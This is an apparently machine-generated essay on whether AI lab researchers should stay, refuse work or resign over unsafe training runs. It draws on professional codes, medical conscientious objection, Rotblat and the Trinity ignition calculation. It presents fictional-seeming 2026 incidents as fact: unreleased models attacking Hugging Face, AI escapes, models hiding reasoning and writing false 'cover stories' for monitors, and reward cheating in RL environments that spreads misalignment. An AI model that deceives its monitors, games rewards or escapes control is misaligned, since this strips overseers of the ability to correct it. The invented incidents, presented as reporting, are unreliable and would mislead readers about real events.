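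Anthropic compared the same model before and after, so this is much better evidence that cheating spreads to other behaviour than a comparison of two different products would be. It does not show how much damage a few bad environments would do in a large mix of mostly sound ones. Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause of misalignment, or even of the July incidents.

Given this result, a worried researcher could ask the lab who has checked the environments for the next run, how many they flagged, and what happened to those, rather than asking it to understand the whole model first. Fortune (2026) reported in September that both companies had pointed to their RL environments as a source of the problem, so either company should take these questions seriously.

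### Withholding a release is a different decision

Reuters reported in September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Withholding a release differs from pausing training because it comes after much or all of the training and doesn't prevent the next run.

A lab can use a model extensively without releasing it. Anthropic had no plans to release its "Model 2", but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it "heavily" for coding, AI agent work and generating data. Anthropic described it as one of many exploratory models it trains without intending to release.

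### What the labs had promised

Anthropic used to have a policy of pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It dropped this commitment in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its reason was the replaceability argument applied to companies, which is that if one company pauses, others will continue. The pledge was weaker than it sounded because Anthropic could always revise the policy.

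The new policy relies more on disclosure. Anthropic publishes a list of safety goals and regular reports on risk, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that falling short of the goals would "reflect poorly" on the company. But Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments, so an employee could use a missed goal to embarrass management but not to prove that it had broken a promise to stop.

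OpenAI's framework is stricter on one point, because it requires safeguards once a model in development reaches the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risks of developing the model. This rule was relevant in August, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. However, the framework lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

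Anthropic paused some of its RL six months after dropping its pledge, so a lab may delay training without having promised to. It is less clear whether a promise would make a reluctant lab delay, because labs write these policies themselves and can change them.

OpenAI's proposal to require safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues would come closer to testing whether a lab will delay training. OpenAI published it on 28 September, three days before restarting its own training. It later justified the restart by citing security tests, repairs, and better monitoring and shutdown systems, rather than a finished safety case. This fits its description of safety cases as something to aim for, but the September pause is therefore little evidence of whether OpenAI would hold a run for months over inadequate documentation.

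### From pausing alone to pacing together

Anthropic distinguishes between pacing within a company, where managers choose safety over speed when the two conflict, and pacing across the field, which needs coordination between companies and governments. All of OpenAI's and Anthropic's pacing in 2026 was within a company. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's August pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she thinks pacing means labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than delaying for a fixed period.

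Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps for the whole field: outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous They Can't Control* (2026), a hostile commentary, quotes Amodei as writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A researcher who refuses to work on any large run is therefore asking for much more than Amodei is.

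More than 1,200 AI company employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter to Washington, which doesn't ask any company to cancel its next run. Anthropic says some of its senior leaders signed it, along with many other employees. The leaders' support makes the letter less risky to sign, so it is weaker evidence that staff are ready to defy their managers.

Pachocki has gone further in saying when labs should stop, arguing in September that they had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed. In *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, Mink pointed out that Pachocki was writing days after OpenAI had launched Astra with confident claims about its alignment, and that his plan needed specifics.

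Some specifics came in November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that labs compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has N tokens and p(wᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ)

L is the log-perplexity, and a lower value means better predictions. On samples of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, and the company expects further major abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4's uncertainty about each token was equivalent to a choice among about 2.5 equally likely options, compared with about 2.1 for the model at 0.76.

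Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and commit to not crossing them until they get better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example of a milestone that would lift a limit is finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, as reported in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). Under such limits, lack of understanding would be reason enough to stop, even without an incident. He also wants developers to agree on how to test safety cases before anyone first uses a model, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

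But a perplexity limit is poorly suited to large RL runs. Perplexity measures what a model learned in pretraining, and Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this misses at least half the picture. OpenAI's figures show little improvement in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, so most of the progress in that period came from RL and other later training. A limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges that written reasoning makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity, so how well a limit would work for RL runs depends heavily on what his "other measurements" turn out to be.

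It would also be hard to know where to set the limit. Pachocki says it was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which scores, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the abilities that appear next. Labs train on different data and divide text into tokens differently, so the same score could mean different things at two companies.

### What stood against waiting

OpenAI said that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computation as the work it monitored. The Next Web notes that OpenAI didn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030 and had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to infrastructure. Altman said that getting safety right mattered more than any company's momentum. But he still expected to release new models soon, and said the pause affected later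 ones.

Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that they filed the paperwork in the same fortnight that they published warnings about AI and released their most powerful models yet. Anthropic has since gone public. Investors want growth, which gives managers a reason to keep pauses short. But another escape could frighten investors, and Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes the companies as trying to reassure both Wall Street and governments. There is no direct evidence that a planned share sale ended any of these pauses early.

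Competition law makes it harder for labs to pause together than alone. American antitrust law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and a private deal between OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their models could look like such an agreement. Anthropic asks for a "lawful, verifiable, effective" way to coordinate, and Amodei has noted that this may need government support.

That support looks doubtful, since President Trump has rejected the idea of a slowdown. His administration seems less concerned about what a company does voluntarily. OpenAI told it in advance about the Astra delay, and a White House official called this a voluntary step. Altman has suggested that labs could discuss perplexity under the White House Accord, in which they agreed to establish safety standards, but the accord is also voluntary.

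Whether rivals waited is difficult to judge from their releases, because a lab finishes most of a model's training well before releasing it. Anthropic released updated versions of its Fable and Mythos models at the start of September, but the LessWrong post on Anthropic's pause suggests that Fable 5.1 had probably spent its last few weeks being cleared for deployment. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its large run. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 specialised chips.

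The companies' accounts of their own training suggest that Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, was also holding back some RL for part of the summer. Anthropic did this because of its own incidents, so its pause is poor evidence that one lab will wait for another. It does show that a lab that pauses doesn't always give the lead to a rival working at full speed. Pachocki's proposal will be a better test, because rivals would have to accept the same limit. The Vanguard USA found no report of any other developer agreeing to it, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether Anthropic or the makers of open-weight models would.

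### The November dispute over further training

By late November, the debate inside the labs had moved beyond short pauses. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders believed researchers could solve the control problem, but others doubted it and said the companies should stop training new models entirely.

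One researcher told her that if labs keep going until their models are smarter than people, the models will be able to trick them. Her sources also said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false "cover story" for their monitors. If true, this would be more serious than what OpenAI has published about Astra. But nobody outside the companies can check these claims, because the sources are anonymous and the models are unreleased. The two dozen people who described the debate did not necessarily all want training to stop.

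Some of those involved would rather keep the most powerful models inside the companies and offer the public limited products built on them. This might prevent misuse by outsiders, but the models that attacked Hugging Face included one that OpenAI had not released. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The spokesperson also said Anthropic had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

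Several employees told Mills that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. Others, who knew directly what could happen if the models were released, feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

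## Should a worried researcher stay, refuse some work, or leave?

In November, employees still working at the labs told Mills that their executives no longer understood the risks. Other researchers with similar fears had left by September. A middle option is to keep the job but refuse the parts of it that seem harmful.

### Staying to do safety work

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, thinks there is more than a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. He also says Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. But he has stayed, and *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as believing that the company "is trying its best".

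The main argument for staying is that a lab's own researchers can examine a model during training and retrain altered versions to see what goes wrong. Outsiders could hardly have run Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed RL environments, because they had neither the environments nor the means to retrain the model. One critic who tells engineers never to join a frontier lab still credits the labs with much of the world's interpretability research.

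The other argument is that worried people make a lab more careful. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers and 100 of them are seriously worried. If 50 of the worried researchers resign, the lab loses 5% of its researchers, but the worried share falls from 10% to about 5%. The lab would be slightly slower and perhaps much less cautious.

The case for staying depends on worried staff having influence, and one attempt at Google suggests how limited that influence can be. In early 2026, a Google DeepMind researcher tried to stop the company from supplying AI to the US military without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He collected signatures from about 250 colleagues and wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms. Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, passed the proposal to policy staff. Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, signed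 a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon.

Google signed a deal in April anyway, and the researcher left. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reports that multiple employees have publicly said they resigned over the deal. The researcher thinks he may have made the Pentagon more hesitant, but he didn't get the restrictions he wanted, even though he had better access to senior people than most engineers do. A safety researcher who asks for two more weeks of tests may do better, because that is a much smaller request.

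### Refusing from inside

People who advise refusing think a lab would hurt itself by punishing a refusal, because colleagues and investors will notice if it fires a respected researcher for declining dangerous work. A researcher who isn't fired keeps a position that someone less scrupulous might have filled, and shows colleagues that they can refuse too. Refusing openly every day may also be more convincing than resigning, because the researcher keeps risking punishment.

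Sceptics reply that instead of firing a researcher for refusing, the lab can give them unimportant work and wait for an unrelated mistake that makes a dismissal look reasonable. Labs do dismiss safety researchers, as OpenAI did with Korbak, Balesni and Wang. A refusal is also harder to verify than a resignation, because outsiders can't easily tell whether someone who stayed has stopped contributing to the runs they object to. The researcher may not be sure either, since it's easy to find reasons why the next task is harmless.

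One early OpenAI employee reports committing from the first day not to work on anything harmful, including making models more capable. This ruled out improving RL from human feedback and working on specifications of model behaviour, although the employee had many opportunities to do such work. The commitment allowed research on what happens when training optimises a model so strongly for a reward that the reward stops measuring what the designers wanted.

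This is evidence that a person can refuse a lot of work and keep a job at a frontier lab. But the employee calls the experience unusual, citing a different company culture at the time, a very relaxed first manager and an existing reputation in the field. A new hire may have none of these advantages. The case also doesn't show that refusing changed what OpenAI trained.

Alignment and capabilities work overlap so heavily that a researcher who refuses all work that could make a model more capable may have to give up much of alignment research. Declining one run until someone has checked its environments is easier to keep to, and the lab then knows what it would have to do to get the researcher's help.

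### The case against working there at all

The critic who tells engineers never to join a lab worries that most safety work there makes further scaling easier, or makes it look acceptable, without solving the hard problems. For example, one team might build a test for a dangerous ability, and another team might use it to improve the product. The critic doesn't expect labs to force safety researchers to build more capable models.

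The critic also doubts that a new employee could do much good as a whistleblower. Labs will probably share their most sensitive information only with senior staff. A whistleblower can usually sound the alarm only once, so they may wait for better evidence until it's too late. And evidence that seems conclusive to a researcher may not persuade a politician. These are good reasons not to take a junior job in the hope of exposing a disaster, but weaker reasons for a senior researcher who already sees the training results to leave.

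The claim about safety work is harder to judge. If a lab would start a run even without a better monitor, the monitor probably makes the run safer. If the lab would wait for the monitor, building it brings the run forward, and the work helps only if the added safety outweighs the lost time. An outsider can rarely tell which is true, but someone who attends the lab's meetings might.

Another argument for leaving is that employing well-known safety researchers makes a company look more responsible to recruits and regulators, even if it ignores their advice. On this view, a researcher who does only careful safety work can still help the company continue with everything else.

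This argument has some force, but staff can decline to reassure people without resigning. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence was the opposite of reassuring, and it carried more weight because he still worked there. The argument applies more strongly to someone who stays and never speaks publicly.

### What the people who left objected to

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September, according to PBS, although Nolan says it was Monday. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Axios' *Scoop* reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He still held equity in OpenAI.

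He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but expected that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek account of his interview with The Wall Street Journal, says he found the company's safety efforts sincere. He had nonetheless concluded that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

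In a thread that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* gives in Turkish, Coxon asked lab researchers whether they want to start an RL run for a superintelligence without rigorously understanding its mind. But he was asking about a future run, and he worked on pretraining. He didn't claim to have refused a particular assignment. He was optimistic about agreements between American labs to control their pace, and thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

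Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, an independent evaluator. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He thinks Anthropic has avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. He says even holding progress at its current pace could be a win, and he doesn't ask for any particular run to stop.

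Benton moved to METR because the public can't see what happens inside the labs. He doubts that governments will be willing to restrain AI as long as a company could lose control of its systems without anyone outside knowing. He wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report near-misses as well as incidents, and let independent assessors check whether their safety frameworks are adequate.

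Josh Engels also went to METR, from Google DeepMind's AGI safety team. He had enjoyed the work and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). His main fear was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The Tribune's *DeepMind AI safety researcher Josh Engels resigns, warns of superintelligence risks* quotes him as saying nobody knows how to make AIs "safe enough" for it. His planned research is relevant to RL runs because he wants to find out where misalignment comes from in training and whether current remedies are enough.

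A fourth researcher, Bilal Chughtai, announced on 14 September that he had also resigned from Google DeepMind. DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) reports that he wanted companies to slow down, coordinate and be more open, and that he planned to help more people work on catastrophic risks.

These people objected to the direction of the whole industry. None of them reported being disciplined for declining a run, so their cases are better evidence about leaving than about refusing. Their departures also influenced one another less than some headlines suggest. Benton and Engels had both left before Coxon's post, though Benton says Coxon's resignation made him want to explain his own decision sooner.

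### What followed

Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares this with 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's similar post when he left OpenAI in 2024, and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

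Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon had a better argument than the people who left before him. By September, Americans had turned against data centres, so more of them were ready to listen. He also describes an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is little evidence of whether Coxon is right. It can also obscure who said what. The Indian Express attributed Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% to Coxon.

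Outsiders probably learned more about opinion inside Anthropic from current employees' replies than from the resignation alone. Hubinger gave his estimate in response to Coxon and wrote that "Jacob is correct here". Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, said in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned. But these two employees chose to speak, so their views may not be representative of the company.

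An effect on training is much harder to find. Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published his essay on pacing the frontier, and Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators permanent access similar to employees'. The resignation may have encouraged this, but the employees' petition and Anthropic's own pause both came first. To separate Coxon's influence from everything else, someone would need to know when Amodei began writing and what he planned to promise.

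Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic attributes any of its 2026 pauses to a resignation. Coxon accepted that his leaving would not slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

Benton and Engels might affect training less publicly through their work at METR, which had already helped to expose weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. If they help METR find more weaknesses and the labs fix them, their departures will have changed how labs train.

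### Evidence from eroding democracies

Political scientists have studied a similar choice under elected governments that were weakening their countries' democracies. Pinckney and Trilling (2024) examined 293 tactics used by people in the institutions such governments rely on. About 57% of the tactics were verbal or physical protest. Verbal protest succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 67% for noncooperation, such as refusing to carry out a task.

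They also looked at campaigns to win over these institutions. When a campaign relied mainly on quiet outreach, the institution moved towards democracy about 39% of the time. Campaigns that relied mainly on pressure did worse than no campaign. If labs worked the same way, a researcher would do better to refuse a task, or talk quietly with colleagues, than to publish an angry letter.

But the sample is small, shifts in loyalty are rare, and the figures are only correlations. People may refuse to cooperate mainly when they already have a good chance of winning. A judge who refuses to approve an illegal order has a power that the law gives to few others, whereas a lab can often give a refused task to another engineer. Success in this research means a move towards democracy, which has no clear equivalent in a training run.

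Most people in these cases apparently risked their careers and friendships, much as a lab employee does, and not the violence and prison one might expect defectors under such governments to face. The study is therefore some reason to try refusing before resigning, but it doesn't mean a researcher who refuses has a 67% chance of getting a run postponed.

### Visibility, replacement and access

A public resignation can reach people who would never hear about an internal dispute, but the person leaving has little control over how many it reaches. Sharma and Coxon left the same company seven months apart, and one of their resignation posts got about a hundred times as many views as the other. An internal refusal reaches far fewer people, but they include the managers who assign work on the run. Someone who stays and works quietly is the least visible, which may help if managers listen more readily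 to people who don't embarrass them.

Which people object may matter more than how many. The Google DeepMind researcher guessed that Google wouldn't care if 100 random engineers quit, but might care about ten who were hard to replace. If he was right, a lead who understands why the last run failed has far more leverage than someone whose work five colleagues could take over. One advantage of refusing work over quitting is that the lab may not hire a less worried replacement while the position is filled, though it can still give the work to someone else on the team.

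Researchers who resign lose access to unreleased models and internal test results, though they can regain some of it by joining an evaluator. For example, when METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they analysed more than 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. But evaluators depend largely on what companies agree to show them. Researchers who stay but refuse some work can also lose access if the lab moves them off sensitive projects.

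### How pay and colleagues affect judgement

A researcher with valuable shares has a financial incentive to believe that the work is acceptable, at least until the next shares vest. Coxon could have waited two months and argued that the money would do more good if he gave it away. But there may be another vesting date after that one, and the same argument would apply again. By leaving when he did, he made it harder to claim that he was protecting his stake in Anthropic.

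Colleagues can have a similar effect. According to Reporter.gr, Coxon said that many people in the industry now use words like "crunchtime" and "endgame" for the approach to self-improving AI. He told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. Someone who hears every day that the race is nearly over may find it hard to seriously consider waiting. Leaving doesn't remove social pressure, though, because a person whose new friends all admire resignations may be slow to admit that staying would have done more good.

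It's also easier to say one would resign than to do it. In autumn 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences what they would do if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of those surveyed, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out to the media or online.

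The survey records what researchers said seven years ago about a different issue. Only 524 of the 3,030 people contacted answered any part of it, and those who cared about AI ethics may have been more likely to reply. The 31% also includes people who would only threaten to leave. Google's military deal in 2026 was a partial test of such intentions. Some employees resigned, but there are no reports that close to a third of its AI researchers left. The test was only partial because the deal was broader than a decision to build autonomous weapons.

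### Which jobs favour which choice

Staying makes most sense for people whose work can stop or change a run, such as an engineer who can halt training after a serious alert or a researcher who checks RL environments before the lab uses them. If they leave, the run may go ahead with weaker checks. But they should be able to name something the lab did differently in the past year because of them. If they can't, they may have overestimated their influence.

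Refusing suits someone who objects to a task that they can separate from the rest of their job. Suppose an engineer who prepares training environments learns that the next run will include some that reviewers flagged and nobody fixed. She can decline to prepare that run, say what repairs would change her mind, and continue with other work. Her refusal will carry more weight if she has a strong reputation and few colleagues can do what she does. She also needs to be able to afford losing her job, or her managers may expect her to give in.

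Leaving is a better choice for someone whose whole job is to make models more capable and who thinks the company should stop doing so. A pretraining researcher like Coxon can't easily refuse the harmful part of the job and keep the rest. Leaving also suits people the lab could easily replace but whose skills an evaluator or government badly needs, and people who have raised a specific danger, been ignored, and have no one else inside to tell.

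Researchers who don't know which description fits them may do best to start by refusing an assignment, because they can still resign later. If they resign first, they can't easily come back to question the next run. The lab's response will also help them decide whether to stay. They have more influence than they thought if the lab fixes the environments, and less reason to stay if it immediately gives the same work to a colleague.

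## What do other professions and past scientists show about refusing?

Engineers and doctors have written rules about when to turn down an assignment, and scientists have several times stopped or left work they considered dangerous. AI researchers have no such rules of their own, but the large computing and engineering societies have codes that apply to any researcher who joins.

### What the written codes require

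The Association for Computing Machinery's *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (ACM, 2018) calls for "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning systems. If developers can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed". Frontier models fit this description well, but a lab that keeps testing its model after release has arguably complied.

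The rule is also about deployment, not training, and the boundary between them isn't obvious. A strict reader would count the heavy internal use of Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" as deployment. An RL run that gives an unfinished model tools is harder to classify.

Other parts of the ACM code apply earlier. ACM wants professionals to consider the public good in research, design and testing, and to carefully analyse systems' emergent properties. They should report signs of risk and may need to blow the whistle if leaders don't act, though ACM warns that misguided reports also do harm. If harm is predictable or unavoidable, the best option may be not to implement the system.

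The clearest support for refusing is ACM's statement that a professional's ethical judgment "should be the final guide in deciding whether to work on the ...". That sentence ends a passage about people who lack the skills for a job, so a manager could read it as applying only to them. ACM also expects members to challenge an unethical rule through existing channels before breaking it, and to accept responsibility if they do, which is close to how philosophers define conscientious objection.

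The engineering codes give public safety more weight but don't mention AI training. Members of IEEE, the main society for electrical and electronics engineers, agree to hold public safety paramount and to promptly disclose anything that might endanger the public. IEEE's code doesn't distinguish between training and deployment. NSPE, the US National Society of Professional Engineers, has more specific rules. Engineers whose judgment is overruled in a way that endangers life or property must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority. If a client insists on plans that don't meet engineering standards, the engineers must notify the authorities and withdraw from the project.

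This duty to withdraw works because bridges and boilers have standards. An engineer can show that a planned beam is thinner than the standard requires. Large RL runs have no agreed equivalent, so a researcher who wanted to follow the same rule would have nothing to compare the run with. But the ACM says professionals have a duty to see that standards of care are developed for systems built into society's infrastructure where none exist.

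### Who enforces the codes

Under its complaints procedure, ACM can admonish a member, bar them from conferences or publications, or expel them, but it can't stop them working in computing. Its officers can decline any complaint at their discretion. The procedure applies only to individual members, so ACM can't use it to penalize nonmembers or a lab that ignores the code.

Doctors have much more to lose than engineers. The trade magazine Design World points out that someone who practises medicine without a licence in Texas can go to jail, whereas most American engineers have no licence and most engineering codes lack the force of law. NCEES, the council that runs the American engineering licensing exams, introduced one for software engineers in 2013 but dropped it after only 81 candidates took it in five sittings. AI researchers don't need a licence, so a lab can't threaten to replace an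 objector with someone unlicensed, and an objector can't say that they would lose their licence by taking part.

Professional societies can update their codes, as the British civil engineers' institution, ICE (2026), did in April, partly because of AI. But a society that told all its members to refuse a kind of work could run into competition law. NSPE's code once banned competitive bidding, which the society defended as protecting public safety. The US Supreme Court ruled against the ban in 1978, and the society had to remove it. NSPE notes that engineers may still refuse to bid individually. A ban on unsafe training runs would be more clearly about safety than a ban on competitive bidding, but the case shows that good intentions don't exempt a profession from antitrust law.

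### Conscientious objection in medicine

Medicine has the most detailed rules for refusing. *Origin of “Conscientious Objection” in Health Care* traces the practice to a 1967 British law that legalised abortion and allowed doctors to decline to provide it. The paper opposes the practice and argues that lawmakers were wrong to borrow the term from military service. Unlike conscripts, doctors choose to join their profession. AI researchers also chose their jobs, so critics can make the same complaint about them.

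The American Medical Association gives doctors considerable latitude to follow deeply held beliefs, on several conditions. Before taking on a patient, they should say which services they won't provide. They must still treat emergencies, and they should tell patients about every relevant option, including those they object to. In general they should refer the patient to someone else, and a doctor who objects even to that should explain impartially how to find the service. They should continue the patient's other care or end the relationship properly. They should also consider the burden their refusal places on colleagues.

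The World Medical Association's international code (WMA, 2022) is similar but doesn't expressly require referral. It allows a doctor to object only if the objection neither harms the patient nor endangers the patient's health. The doctor must disclose the objection immediately and give the patient enough information to consult someone else. According to Jones's *Conscience Remains the Soul of the Medical Profession*, some doctors pressed for a duty to refer, but the association rejected it.

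Bioethicists disagree about whether doctors should be able to object at all. *Do not harm*, a defence of objection, describes the range of opinion. Some think professionals should never have to act against their conscience, even by referring a patient. Others think refusing a legal service is incompatible with the job. Most seem to favour a compromise with conditions like the AMA's. Savulescu and Schuklenk (2016), in *Doctors Have no Right to Refuse Medical Assistance in Dying*, take a restrictive view and suggest removing the right to object, choosing candidates without objections for the relevant specialities, or letting people other than doctors provide the service.

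Much of the evidence about harm to patients comes from Italy, where over 60% of gynaecologists object to abortion, and over 80% do in some regions. *The “architecture of distancing”* links this to waits that often exceed four weeks and to an estimated 21,000 women a year who travel outside their region for care. Charrier, Bo and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of conscientious objection on voluntary abortion in Italy*, measure the extra load on the remaining doctors by comparing their workload with what it would be if everyone took part. If a fraction c of doctors object and the work is shared evenly among the rest, that ratio is

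1 / (1 − c)

At 60% each remaining doctor does 2.5 times as much, and at 80% five times as much.

But *The no correlation argument* warns that the Italian ministry's figures can't show whether objection restricts access. Age, location and clinic hours also affect waiting times, and only data on individual women could separate these causes. This criticism of the national statistics is fair, though it would be surprising if removing four out of five doctors from a service made no difference.

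*Quotas* takes its title from a proposal to limit how many doctors may object, so that patients can still get an abortion. The proposal shows that the medical rules are meant to protect a doctor's conscience while keeping the service going. An AI researcher who only wants to avoid taking part could accept similar rules, but one who wants the run to stop could not, because giving notice and passing the work to a colleague would help the lab carry on.

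Refusal also harms a different party in AI than in medicine. A doctor who refuses leaves a patient without a lawful treatment they asked for, whereas an AI researcher withholds labour from a lab, usually to try to protect people who never asked for the model. The strongest complaint against medical objectors therefore applies less well to AI researchers, although delaying a model could still hurt people who would have benefited from it.

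### Stopping a job because it is unsafe

Oil rigs, chemical plants and building sites often give workers stop-work authority, which lets anyone who sees a serious hazard halt the job, whatever their rank. American offshore rules, which regulators strengthened in 2013, require operators to let everyone on a facility stop work or decline a task when there is imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Others must comply with a stop order immediately. A designated person then decides whether the danger has passed and records the decision to resume in writing.

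A worker who stops a job this way may fully support drilling the well and only want to repair a valve first, so they aren't making a moral objection. Their employer gave them the power to stop work, so they aren't disobeying anyone. They also stop everyone's work, whereas a conscientious objector stops only their own. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts is a version of this practice.

Workers can use stop-work authority only if they recognise the hazard. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig already had this authority in April 2010, when they got abnormal readings from a pressure test on the well and convinced themselves that the cause was harmless. The blowout that evening killed 11 people. The offshore rules also apply to imminent danger. An AI engineer could invoke such a rule if an agent were probing the network, but would find it harder to do so on the grounds that the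 model may have learned something nobody can see.

### Rotblat and the end of the German threat

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944. He feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, and thought the threat of retaliation might be the only way to stop Hitler from using it. In his essay *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), he recalls his shock when General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat learned late in 1944 that Germany had given up on a bomb, he asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

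People often describe Joseph Rotblat as the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project on moral grounds. Rotblat wrote that some colleagues stayed because they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, some because they believed it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others because they feared for their careers. They had little chance to learn from his example, because he agreed not to tell them why he was leaving after security officers wrongly suspected him of planning to spy. The official reason was worry about his wife, who was trapped in Poland.

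His departure had no visible effect on the bomb, which the project tested less than seven months later. He had more influence afterwards. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War to discuss arms control, and in 1995 he and the conferences shared the Nobel Peace Prize.

Rotblat worked on the bomb because he feared Germany would build one first. He left when he learned that Germany had abandoned its effort, not because he failed to understand the bomb. Few people who justify frontier work by pointing to a rival have said what evidence about that rival would make them stop. Rotblat's test was unusually easy to apply, however, because it was a yes-or-no question. A lead over Chinese labs is harder to judge because it is a matter of degree, and it can shrink again after someone resigns.

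### The calculation before the Trinity test

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb would get hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, starting a reaction that would spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who was leading the bomb design work, took this seriously enough to cross the country to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe soon checked Teller's reasoning and concluded that the reaction wouldn't happen. Nobody refused to continue, and the project went on while physicists did further calculations.

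A fire in the atmosphere can sustain itself only if the burning air gains energy faster than it loses it. In symbols, there must be some temperature T at which

G(T) > L(T)

where G is the rate at which fusion releases energy and L is the rate at which the hot air loses it, mostly as radiation. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a report dated August 1946, a year after the test. They found that the losses were greater at every temperature they considered.

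Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) assumed a rate that favoured ignition. The calculation shows that people can sometimes rule out a disaster without a full theory. It needed only an upper limit on how fast fusion would release energy and a lower limit on how fast that energy would be lost. AI researchers can count how often a model misbehaves in tests, but they don't know of any quantity that has to exceed another before a model can turn against its developers.

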